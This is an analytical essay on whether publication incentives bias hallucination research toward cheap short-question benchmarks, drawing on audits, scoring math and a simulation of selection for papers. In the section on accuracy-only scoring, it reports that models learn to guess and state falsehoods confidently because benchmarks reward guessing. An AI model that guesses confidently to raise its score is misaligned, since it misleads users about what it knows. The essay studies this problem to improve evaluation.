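# How publication incentives shape which failures hallucination research measures

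## What hallucination benchmarks are and what the charge against them says

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to produce its own. Researchers call it a hallucination when a model presents something false or unsupported as true. They try to measure how often hallucinations occur and to catch them when they do. Critics charge that researchers favour tests that are quick to build, score and publish over tests of the errors that matter to people who use or oversee models.

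One of the two broad kinds of hallucination is the factuality error, a statement that conflicts with facts about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A faithfulness error is a statement that the source text does not support, whether or not it is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from several systems' summaries of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One summary began with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", but the article mentions Khan as Goldsmith's likely rival, never as a former mayor. Another correctly dated the election to 2016,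 but the article does not give the date, so this is a faithfulness error and not a factuality error. Papers define hallucination differently, and only 35% of those audited in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) define it as a confident or plausible error.

### Benchmarks and detectors

Hallucination research mainly produces benchmarks and detectors. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models or methods. A detector scores how likely a model's answer is to be a hallucination, so it can warn users when an answer looks bad. Detectors are also tested on benchmarks, which consist of answers that a person or program has already labelled as hallucinations or not.

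*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes how detectors differ in what they need to work. Some use the model's internal states, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't expose. Others ask the model the same question 5 to 20 times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of possible hallucination, which multiplies the cost of every query. A third group compares the answer with a source text, when there is one. Another option is to ask a language model, called a model judge, whether the answer is correct.

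A benchmark's builders must choose the task, the subject area, the source of the answers, who labels them, and how to score the result. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents one example, SimpleQA, a benchmark from OpenAI. The model under test answers 4,326 short questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, on subjects from science and politics to television. A program based on ChatGPT labels each answer by comparing it with a reference answer on which two human trainers had agreed. Wei and colleagues estimated from a third trainer's answers to 1,000 of the questions that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty.

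For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to write 30,000 plausible but wrong answers. They could label these with little extra work because they knew which answers they had asked ChatGPT to falsify. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, warn that such labels can be wrong, because a model may fail to follow the instruction to hallucinate. HaluEval also contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies, each labelled by three people, and 19.5% of these contained a hallucination. Li and colleagues had kept the queries on which ChatGPT's replies varied most, since those were the most likely to go wrong, so this figure does not estimate how often ChatGPT hallucinated in normal use.

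The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two models. Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE are easy to compute and measure how much of its wording an answer shares with a reference answer. SimpleQA's grader sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The last category covers abstention, when a model declines to answer or says that it does not know. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right and 60.8% wrong, and left 1.0% unattempted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and left 35.0% unattempted. GPT-4o ranks higher when only right answers count, but subtracting a point for each wrong answer puts Claude ahead, at −7.2 per hundred questions to GPT-4o's −22.6. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks count only right answers, and that this rewards models for guessing.

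Detectors need a different kind of score, usually AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated answers suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer, the detector gets only one in the wrong order, the pair where the hallucinated answer scored 0.4 and the correct one 0.6. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

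The AUROC depends on the labels as much as on the detector. If the answer with a score of 0.6 had been mislabelled as correct and was really a hallucination, correcting the label would change the AUROC to 1.0 without any change to the detector, because all three hallucinated answers would then rank above the single correct one.

### From translation to agents

Early work looked at tasks in which the model worked from a source, such as a text or an image. In machine translation, a hallucination was a translation detached from the original. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of a German sentence about the need for rigorous checks that was translated into English as a passage beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". In image captioning, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object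 Hallucination in Image Captioning*, found that a model described a woman as sitting on a bench that was not in the picture. A standard metric gave this caption 0.87 and one without the bench 0.54. They therefore devised a measure that counts invented objects, though only among the 80 kinds labelled in an existing dataset. In later work on summarization, Maynez and colleagues found hallucinated content in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries they examined.

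*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) described work on hallucination in question answering as at an early stage. That soon changed, because models had become good enough for people to ask them questions without supplying a source. The word "hallucination", which had meant conflict with a source, came to include conflict with facts about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this shift in some detail. Short factual questions became a common test, from the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) to SimpleQA three years later.

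Chatbots brought freer conversation, which HaluEval covered with general queries. Retrieval systems, which look up documents and give them to the model with the question, made faithfulness to a source important again. Research then extended to agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, often with tools such as a search engine. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes different types of error at different stages of an agent's work. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 693 agent runs averaging 7.6 steps. The six earlier detection datasets they compared it with contain only single-step answers. The best model they tested identified the step where a run first went wrong only 41.1% of the time.

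### The charge in four claims

Critics of AI benchmarks in general also complain about incentives. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 publications that criticise such benchmarks. Two of the recurring complaints are that researchers gain more from publishing new models and techniques than from careful evaluation, and that benchmarks neglect what users need. One study in the review compared medical benchmarks with clinicians' stated needs and found none for the tasks that clinicians most urgently wanted help with. For hallucination specifically, the survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) concludes that existing datasets mostly test isolated tasks and the correctness of the output.

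The charge against hallucination benchmarks combines four claims, each of which could be true or false separately. The claims are that some designs take less effort to publish than others, that these designs dominate, that they stay in use after their faults become known, and that their results do not hold when models are used in practice.

Benchmark builders are often candid about cost. Maynez and colleagues chose one-sentence summaries partly because people can annotate them more easily, and used 500 articles because human judgement on the whole test set would have cost too much. Raunak and colleagues complained that manual detection gets in the way of "fast experimental cycles". These remarks are good evidence that some designs cost less to build and run. Whether those designs also take less time and money to publish depends on how reviewers treat them, which we can't learn from the builders'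 remarks. Checking the claim would require comparing the hours and money spent on each benchmark with how it fared in peer review.

Whether cheap benchmarks dominate may depend on what one counts. Chen and colleagues compared 23 earlier detection benchmarks and found only a handful that test retrieval systems, all with fairly short documents. But most of the 23 use answers that models produced naturally and labels that came from people, which are the expensive choices, and this fits poorly with the simplest version of the charge. A list of benchmarks also reveals little about adoption, the use of a benchmark by people other than its creators, which researchers usually estimate from citations. A cheap benchmark that everybody uses could have more influence than many careful ones.

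A benchmark can become a poor measure because it contains mistakes or because it is saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models from one another. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reported both problems in TruthfulQA. The claim that such benchmarks persist needs evidence that people kept using one as a measure after a report like this. A citation that only repeats the criticism should not count.

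The claim about carry-over concerns construct validity, or how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether a model that does well on short questions will also do well in long answers full of facts. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested this with 16 models and 600 queries, and found that the same model can give a fact correctly when asked for it alone and get it wrong inside a longer answer. This is evidence of a gap between two kinds of test question, but a full check would compare benchmark results with the errors people meet when they use the models for their own purposes. Some benchmark builders already caution readers against assuming that link. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, carries a warning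 against treating its scores as proof that a system is safe to deploy.

### Rival explanations

Even if all four claims were true, they would not show that publication incentives caused the pattern. No known study tests that causal link directly, and at least four other explanations predict much the same pattern.

One alternative explanation is the cost of ground truth, the correct answers used to label a model's output. For *AgentHallu*, ten annotators with graduate-level training in AI initially agreed 98.9% of the time on whether an agent run contained a hallucination, but only 77.9% of the time on which step was to blame. They settled the rest by discussion. Chen and colleagues say that benchmark builders typically plant errors when hiring human annotators would cost too much. A researcher with no interest in publishing would face the same cost. This explanation is hard to separate fully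 from incentives, because whether a cost deters people depends on what they expect to gain by paying it. But cheaper labels, for instance from better model judges, should help distinguish the two. If cost was the obstacle, builders should move on to long documents and many-step tasks. If they instead produce more short-question benchmarks, faster, publication rewards become the more plausible explanation.

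Critics tend to underrate experimental control as a reason for using artificial errors. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) explains that translation hallucinations are rare in clean data and hard to study, so researchers provoke them. Raunak and colleagues put a common word in front of sentences from the training data. This caused hallucinations in 51 of the 100 sentences that the model had memorised most strongly, but in only 1 of 100 random sentences. They could not have made this comparison by waiting for errors to occur naturally. If researchers use artificial errors for control, these errors should appear mainly in papers about causes, while papers that rate detectors for practical use should mostly use natural ones. Artificial errors in papers that rate detectors would need another explanation.

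Habit may also play a part. HaluEval takes its questions, dialogues and articles from older datasets, and *AgentHallu* takes some of its questions from SimpleQA. But reuse also saves money, so it isn't enough to show that habit is the cause. A better test would be whether researchers keep using an old design when a new one costs no more and is no harder to publish. If they did, habit would be the more likely reason. If that test isn't possible, one could compare research communities that have the same publishing rules but inherited different datasets.

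Finally, model developers want tests they can run repeatedly while building a model, and good scores help them sell it. Wei and colleagues listed ease of use for researchers among SimpleQA's design goals. People at companies also publish, but they presumably depend less on conference acceptance than academics do. If company and university benchmarks share the same short, easily graded designs, publication pressure is not needed to explain them. The suspicion about academic publishing gets stronger if companies rely on quite different tests for their own decisions.

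The clearest evidence for the incentive explanation would come from a change in the rewards while everything else stayed the same. For example, a conference might start requiring papers about detectors to use natural errors and human labels. Researchers could then compare the benchmarks in its submissions and accepted papers, before and after the change, with those at conferences that kept their old rules.

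## Why publication rewards might favour some benchmarks: the arguments and models

The case that publication rewards shape hallucination benchmarks rests mostly on theory and on researchers' accounts of their own field. The most detailed theory comes from outside AI. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) ask why poor methods persist in fields such as psychology decades after people first complained about them. They argue that scientists' careers depend on how many papers they publish, so methods that yield more papers become more common. This can happen even if every scientist is honest and nobody plans it.

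### How selection for papers can spread poor methods

The argument applies the logic of natural selection to labs. Labs use different methods, and some methods lead to more papers, which bring jobs, funding and students. Those students then use the same methods when they start their own labs. Smaldino and McElreath simulated this process on a computer to test whether it is enough to lower standards.

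The simulation has 100 labs. Each has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100, which stands for everything the lab does to avoid false results. Careful work takes longer, so at each time step a lab starts a study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e).

The lab then tests a hypothesis. Only one new hypothesis in ten is true. If the hypothesis is true, the lab finds support for it with probability *W*, which Smaldino and McElreath call power. If it is false, the lab wrongly finds support for it with probability

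α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e),

so more effort means fewer false positives. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

After each round, the program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten and opens a copy of the one that has earned the most from its publications. The new lab uses the same methods as the lab it was copied from, occasionally with a small random change.

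Under these formulas, a lab with a given power publishes more if it puts less effort into each study. For example, two labs might both have power of 0.8, but one has effort of 75, the starting value for all labs, and the other has effort of 15. The higher-effort lab starts a study in 62.5% of time steps and finds support for 5% of the false hypotheses it tests. It therefore publishes about 7.8 papers per 100 steps, 36% of which report something false. The lower-effort lab starts a study in 76.5% of steps and finds support for 20% of the false hypotheses it tests. It publishes about 19.9 papers per 100 steps, 2.5 times as many, and 69% of them report something false. When Smaldino and McElreath held power fixed and let effort vary, effort fell over the generations and the share of false results rose.

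They then let labs repeat published studies, under conditions that should have favoured careful work. Journals published every replication, and a lab whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from the original paper. Effort still fell to the minimum, though more slowly when half of all studies had to be replications. With enough replication, careful labs could score higher on average, but the highest-scoring labs were careless ones that had escaped detection by luck. Their methods spread because only the top-scoring lab in each sample reproduces.

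Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of this in real research. They chose statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists, because a well-known 1962 paper had already urged psychologists to increase it. They gathered 44 reviews of studies published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 0.24 and did not improve over the period. They call their evidence persuasive but not conclusive, which seems right, because power would also stay low if researchers couldn't afford larger samples.

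### How well the simulation fits machine learning

Some of the assumptions fit benchmark research well. Benchmarks differ in how much work goes into them, and their builders' remarks about the cost of annotation suggest that careful work slows output. Copying is probably easier than in psychology, because researchers can download each other's data and code. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues apply the same idea to AI as a whole in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*. They describe benchmarks as a selection environment and argue that when one selection rule dominates, ideas that don't fit it have nowhere to persist.

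The assumption about positive results fits benchmark papers less well than papers about new methods. A method that fails to improve on older ones is hard to publish, but a benchmark paper can succeed whether the models do well or badly, and bad results may even make it more interesting. The nearest thing to a false positive is a benchmark that measures something other than what its makers say, which is a failure of construct validity. Simple replication would not expose this, because rerunning the same questions with the same faulty labels would give roughly the same score.

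According to Smaldino and McElreath, the result holds if either negative results are harder to publish or lower effort raises a lab's output. If only the second condition holds for benchmarks, the argument still applies, but the pressure is weaker. In the example of the two labs, lower effort multiplied the number of studies by only 1.2 but the number of papers by 2.5, and false positives accounted for the difference.

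The simulation also gives every new result the same reward, but in practice a benchmark that hundreds of groups adopt benefits its makers far more than one that nobody uses. This would reward careful design if researchers chose benchmarks for their quality, but would strengthen the incentive for low-effort designs if they chose whatever was easiest to run. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that the choice is partly social, because peer review norms and investment help decide which tasks a field treats as important.

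It is also unclear how much paper counts matter to careers in hallucination research. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS. Those hired in 2005 had an average of 12.5 publications when they were hired, and those hired in 2013 had 22. Smaldino and McElreath add that many hiring committees try to judge quality, and that in some fields this may be enough to offset the pressure for volume. Comparable figures for people who build benchmarks would be useful.

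### The reward for beating earlier scores

Since at least 2018, critics within machine learning have argued more specifically that researchers often have to beat the best earlier score to get a new method past reviewers. This leaves less time for careful analysis, such as removing parts of the method one by one to see which of them help, or spending as long tuning the older methods as the new one. Either check might shrink or erase the improvement, so researchers have little to gain from running it. The field then reports progress faster than it learns where the progress came from. The reviewing guidelines of the Association for Computational Linguistics warn that a record score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution, presumably because enough reviewers assume otherwise.

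The same reward could influence which benchmarks hallucination researchers use. Someone with a new detector needs a benchmark on which earlier detectors already have scores, preferably one that quickly gives a single number. An old benchmark of short questions meets both criteria, even if nobody thinks it is the best one.

Not every critic blames incentives. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, say the evaluation of generative AI is at a crisis point, but the first reasons they give are technical and would hold even if nobody needed to publish. The systems accept almost any input and can produce almost any output, and their tasks often have no well-defined right answer.

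Ehud Reiter, who studies computer-generated text, made a blunter version of the incentive argument in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* in December 2025. He sees "perverse incentives" for both academics and companies. Academics want to show that their systems score well, and they know their colleagues place little value on careful experiments. Companies use benchmarks as marketing. Reiter says their valuations go up when they report good scores and don't go down when obscure academics question the results.

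Reiter (2025), in *NLG evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, also recalls a conversation with a senior researcher about ROUGE and similar scores. The researcher agreed that the scores didn't mean much but still used them because they made it easy to publish papers and get grants. Such admissions are rare, but this is one person's remark about scoring generated text in general, not about hallucination benchmarks.

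In *Hard to change poor research culture*, however, Reiter (2025) attributes bad experiments largely to habit, because people are used to working in certain ways and see no pressing need to change. In *NLP research culture*, Reiter (2026) complains that researchers still use ROUGE because it is "standard", which could reflect habit, reviewers' expectations, or both. Reiter also thinks that the evaluation of generated text was definitely better in 2025 than in 2015. Publication rewards alone would not easily explain that improvement unless the rewards changed too.

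Reiter would like to see impact evaluation, which measures what a system does for the people who use it, for instance in a randomised trial. *Future of NLG evaluation* (Reiter, 2026) calls this incredibly rare in language research and suggests that this may be because it takes extra time, resources and planning.

### A cost comparison with invented numbers

An invented example shows how such costs could affect what gets published. One team writes short factual questions with reference answers, and a program scores the replies. A second team collects answers that a language model gave to real users in a specialist field such as law, and pays two experts to spend half an hour each on every answer. The figures in this table are made up.

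| | Short questions, scored by program | Answers from real use, labelled by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,000 questions | 500 answers |
| Preparation | 250 hours at $40: $10,000 | 250 hours at $40: $10,000 |
| Expert labels | none | 500 hours at $120: $60,000 |
| Time to finish | 3 months | 9 months |
| Cost of testing another model | about $10 | about $60,000 |

Suppose that in nine months one team can finish three short-question benchmarks for $30,000, while another can finish one realistic benchmark for $70,000. If reviewers accept a quarter of papers about short-question benchmarks, the first team can expect 0.75 accepted papers. The second team would need a 75% chance of acceptance to match that. Even if reviewers thought the realistic benchmark much better and accepted such papers half the time, the first team would still expect more accepted papers. The second team would have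 the advantage if employers valued one respected benchmark above three forgotten ones.

The cost of testing another model may matter more in the long run. The program can score any model against the same reference answers, but an expert's label applies to only one answer, so each new model's answers need new labels. Few other groups could afford to run the second benchmark on their own models, so its makers would probably lose citations.

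This problem mostly goes away for detectors. Once the experts have labelled the 500 answers, anyone can test any number of detectors on them without paying for more labels. So cost should discourage realistic tests of language models more than those of detectors. This might partly explain why most of the 23 detection benchmarks that Chen and colleagues compared used natural answers and human labels.

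### A separate incentive, which acts on models

Kalai and colleagues describe an incentive that acts on language models instead of on researchers. They prove that the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, will produce errors even if the text contains none. These errors are especially likely for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, one should expect the resulting model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the fact, so in OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable.

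"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations survive later training because most tests count only right answers, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. If a model doesn't know 365 people's birthdays and guesses a date for each, on average it will make 364 false statements and score one point more than a model that admits ignorance every time. Developers who select for high scores will tend to choose the model that guesses.

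A penalty for wrong answers removes this advantage. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × c.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means that p/(1 − p) must be greater than *c*. To make answering pay only when the model's confidence is above some threshold *t*, set the penalty at

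c = t/(1 − t).

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly lists 2 points for 0.75.) At a threshold of 0.75, a model with 80% confidence in its answer has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% confidence, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. A threshold of zero gives ordinary accuracy scoring.

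Many hallucination benchmarks already penalise errors, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more of them will help. Of the ten popular tests of general ability they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They contrast guessing with chatbots' overuse of "Certainly" to open answers. Developers can fix that habit with a single test because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's other scores, but a model that stops guessing does worse on most of the tests developers care about.

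A second invented example shows the limits of this argument. Suppose a model is unsure about 20 questions in every hundred and would guess 5 of them correctly. By guessing, it gains 5 points on each of nine accuracy tests and loses 10 points on one hallucination test that deducts 1 point per wrong answer. Averaged over all ten tests, it still finishes 3.5 points ahead of a model that leaves those questions blank. If the penalty is 3 points, however, it loses 40 points on the hallucination test, and adding a second such test would put the other model ahead. The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't prove that extra hallucination benchmarks must fail. Their effect also depends on how much weight people give them, and Kalai and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford, which found that such benchmarks had struggled to catch on.

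They propose adding the penalty to the popular tests and stating it in each question. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. One could call this an open rubric, since the model sees the scoring rule before it answers. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains may score highest only because that penalty happens to favour abstaining, and a model that answers more often would win under a milder one. If the penalty is stated, the best strategy at every threshold is to answer when confidence is above it and abstain otherwise. Evaluators can then vary the threshold and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should.

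An open rubric does not change the questions or the labels. Kalai and colleagues concede that an ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in real use, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and the user. Their scoring treats all errors as equally serious. They support the proposal with theory and the review of ten tests, but they do not train a model under the new rule to see whether it hallucinates less.

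The incentive that accuracy scores give models to guess is separate from the pressure on researchers to publish, although both lead to complaints about benchmarks. Either could exist without the other. Schools mark exams by the number of right answers, and nobody's publication record is involved. A researcher in a hurry to publish could easily add a penalty for wrong answers to a short-question benchmark. Evidence that accuracy scores teach models to guess is therefore not evidence that publication rewards distort research. The two would be connected if researchers stuck to accuracy scores because reviewers expected them, but Kalai and colleagues note that relatively little research has examined what keeps people from adopting hallucination benchmarks.

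### Replies to the charge

Defenders of the field can point out that conferences now reward people for building benchmarks. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, so these papers no longer had to compete directly with papers about new methods. This changed the rewards, but it may not favour careful benchmarks over quick ones. In the invented comparison of the two teams, raising every paper's chance of acceptance by 15 percentage points would gain the first team, with three papers, 0.45 acceptances on average, and the second team, with one paper, 0.15. One could study the track's effect by comparing the labels and sources of answers in benchmark papers from before and after 2021, but the results would be hard to interpret because ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and changed hallucination research at almost the same time.

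Criticism can earn publications too. NIPS's *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning* (2018), a workshop at the same conference under its old name, asked for papers that examined common practices and planned to compile a record of bad ones. In its first year, the datasets track published a review that used 107 survey papers to classify the ways evaluations fail. Researchers have also published re-tests of hallucination benchmarks. However, *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (2025) argues that the conferences have no official mechanism for critiquing flawed papers after publication, which can push critiques into informal channels. A benchmark's makers also lose little from a critique if people keep using and citing the benchmark. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, labs earned publications by checking each other's work, but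 standards still fell because some careless labs kept their rewards.

The third reply is that simple tasks can be good science. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes the basic recipe as splitting the data in two, letting people do what they like with one part, and ranking their models on the other. It credits this recipe with driving progress in machine learning, despite long-standing complaints about narrow tests. Simple questions also make theories easier to work out. Kalai and colleagues build much of their explanation around single factual questions for simplicity, and birthdays are a suitable example because each has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. The researchers would have had good reason to choose that example even without pressure to publish. The reply is weaker when researchers present scores on such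 questions as a measure of how reliable a model is in ordinary use, because that is a claim about construct validity and needs its own evidence.

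## What hallucination papers measure, according to audits and surveys

If publication rewards push researchers towards quick designs, the papers they publish should show signs of it. Several groups have read large numbers of hallucination papers and recorded how the authors defined hallucination, how they measured it and who did the labelling. These audits show what is common in the field, but they are much weaker evidence of why it is common, because none of them recorded how long each study took or what its reviewers thought of it.

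### Many definitions and mostly automatic measures

For *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (2024), Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics research, for "hallucination" and related words such as "fabrication". They found 164 papers released by April 2024 and kept the 103 that dealt substantively with hallucination. Of these, 38 were about conversational systems, 16 summarization, 14 turning data into text and 12 machine translation.

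Only 44 of the 103 papers define hallucination. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted 31 frameworks, which combine attributes such as confidence, conflict with a source and conflict with known facts. What counts as an error depends on the framework. For example, the summary that correctly dated the London election to 2016, although the article gave no date, contains a hallucination under only some of them.

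In the audit, 87 papers tried to measure hallucination. About 35% of those used only statistical scores such as ROUGE, 26% used purpose-built datasets or trained models, 10% relied on human judgement, and 28% combined human judgement with statistical scores. Roughly three in five therefore used no human judges, which fits the claim that researchers mostly use measures that take little time or money, at least up to early 2024.

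The variety of measures is harder to explain by publication incentives. Researchers who need to beat an earlier score have good reason to use the same measure as everyone else, but Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted 25 statistical measures and 18 datasets or models. A wide choice might also help researchers, since they can report whichever measure makes their method look best. Checking whether they do this would require recomputing the results with the measures they left out.

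Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also surveyed people who work on or with language models. They recruited through email, social media and 15 universities picked at random from a list of the top 100 in the United States, and could use 171 of the 223 replies. About three quarters of the respondents were academics. About 47% said they came across hallucinated content occasionally, and another 29% said frequently. Asked to define hallucination in their own words, respondents produced 12 different frameworks, so the inconsistency in the papers probably reflects real disagreement and not just careless writing. The main results cover how often people met hallucinations and what they called them, but not which kinds of error did the most harm.

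### Confident errors and admitted doubt

Kim and colleagues want researchers to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states with confidence. A reader who sees only "1932" gets no warning to check the date, as they would from "I'm not sure, but maybe 1932." To find out how many researchers share this view, they audited 91 papers about text with "hallucination" in the title, published between 2021 and 2025 at five major conferences (ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR, ACL and EMNLP).

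Thirty-two of the papers (35%) were classed as defining hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 36 count any factual error, however the model expresses it, 19 count output that is unfaithful to a source, and 4 count output that contradicts itself. A paper that doesn't use the first definition isn't necessarily at fault. Many of the 19 papers about faithfulness deal with summarization or translation, where comparing the output with the source is the obvious test.

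There are also reasons to doubt how Kim and colleagues coded the papers. They assigned every paper one of the four definitions, but Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that most papers in their own sample gave no definition. The samples differ, but Kim and colleagues probably had to infer some definitions from what the researchers did. They also classified HalluLens as counting any factual error, although Bang and colleagues set out in that paper to separate hallucination from factuality.

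Kim and colleagues also checked whether researchers distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and report that 21 of the 91 papers in their audit (23%) do. That count excludes four papers that draw the distinction but define hallucination as unfaithful or inconsistent output, and it includes papers that mention the distinction without acting on it. In a stricter count based on their list of papers, 15 both define hallucination as a confident error and draw the distinction.

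The remaining 17 papers define hallucination as confident error but don't measure it that way. Ten treat all incorrect answers alike, so an answer that admits doubt can count as a hallucination. This looks like a problem of construct validity, because they measure something broader than they define. The other seven use signs of uncertainty as a proxy for hallucination, which is easier to defend because those signs can reveal confident errors. For example, DeepSeek-V3 stated three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday without hedging, but a detector could still have caught the error because the dates disagreed.

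Kim and colleagues also looked at whether researchers try the simplest remedy, rephrasing the question. If a model then answers correctly, it doesn't need new information. They checked the 31 papers that defined hallucination as a confident error or as any factual error, and either distinguished uncertainty or used it as a stand-in. Of these, 14 concluded that models need outside knowledge or retraining, at least for some errors, and their list shows that 11 of the 14 had not tested rephrasing. Effort is a poor explanation for this, since rephrasing a question takes little work. Researchers may have had little to gain from a check that could make their own method look unnecessary. However, at least four of the 11 papers introduce benchmarks rather than remedies, and Kim and colleagues grouped papers to which the question didn't apply with those that had skipped the test.

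### Why authors might not do what they recommend

Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. All but one said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so.

The percentages are rough because there were only 24 replies. If these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 36% for authors whose work draws the distinction, and from about 80% to 99% for those who think researchers should draw it. These ranges are far apart, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Who chose to answer matters more than chance. Kim and colleagues give neither a response rate nor the wording of these two questions. Authors with strong views about definitions may have been more likely to reply. It is also easy to agree that two things "should be distinguished", so the 23 who did may include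 people who had never thought about it much.

Publication incentives could explain the gap. Separating confident errors from hedged ones requires another label for every answer, and the resulting scores are hard to compare with those of older detectors, a comparison reviewers may want to see. But the authors may have used existing datasets that label answers only as right or wrong, in which case the reason could be cost or habit. Some may have changed their minds since writing their papers. Others may work on summarization, where a model probably has few occasions to say that it doesn't know. The word "uncertainty" can also mean either a hedge in the answer or a number that a detector computes, so an author could think that hedged answers aren't hallucinations and still sensibly use the number to find hallucinations.

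The obvious next step is to ask the same authors for their reasons. If they mostly mentioned reviewers or the need to match earlier results, their answers would be some of the most direct evidence yet for the incentive explanation. If they mostly said that the datasets lacked the right labels, cost would look more important.

The survey also included a question about which dimensions matter most for categorising hallucinations. Nineteen authors chose whether the model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has, and 18 chose the cause of the error. No more than 17% chose the type of task. Because the question was about how to classify errors, an author could pass over the type of task and still care a great deal about harm and the circumstances in which people use models.

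Selecting papers by title is convenient and easy to repeat, but it misses research that uses other terms. The papers that introduced SimpleQA and TruthfulQA don't have "hallucination" in their titles, and neither does Maynez and colleagues' study of summaries. Much of the work on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, doesn't either. The audit therefore probably understates how many researchers separate confidence from error. It also leaves out medical and legal journals, where one might expect more interest in what happens to users.

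### What researchers leave out about human judges

In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) examined how well researchers describe human evaluations of hallucination, which are supposed to be the careful alternative to automatic scores. They searched 12,418 papers published between 2019 and 2024 in seven conferences and two journals. Of these, 1,405 mentioned hallucination or confabulation, and 731 of those also mentioned human evaluation. They ranked the 731 by how often the terms appeared and read the top 150, of which 61 described a total of 64 human evaluations of hallucination.

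They checked each evaluation for ten details that a reader would need to judge or repeat it. The table shows how many of the 64 evaluations lacked each detail.

| Detail | Evaluations without it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers checked the quality of the judgements | 41 |
| What they paid the annotators | 37 |
| What the annotators saw on screen | 34 |
| How often annotators agreed | 20 |
| What skills the annotators needed | 19 |
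| What guidelines they followed | 18 |
| Who they were | 14 |
| How many there were | 11 |
| How the researchers defined hallucination | 5 |
| What type of judgement the annotators made | 2 |

Only 8 evaluations came with all ten details, and 14 came with fewer than half. These counts are not exact. Elsewhere in the paper, Schmidtová and colleagues say that 27 evaluations lack an agreement score and 12 don't say who the annotators were. Missing details don't prove that the work was bad, since researchers may have trained and tested their annotators without writing it down, but readers can't tell whether they did. Because Schmidtová and colleagues started with the papers that mentioned human evaluation most often, reporting in other papers could well be worse.

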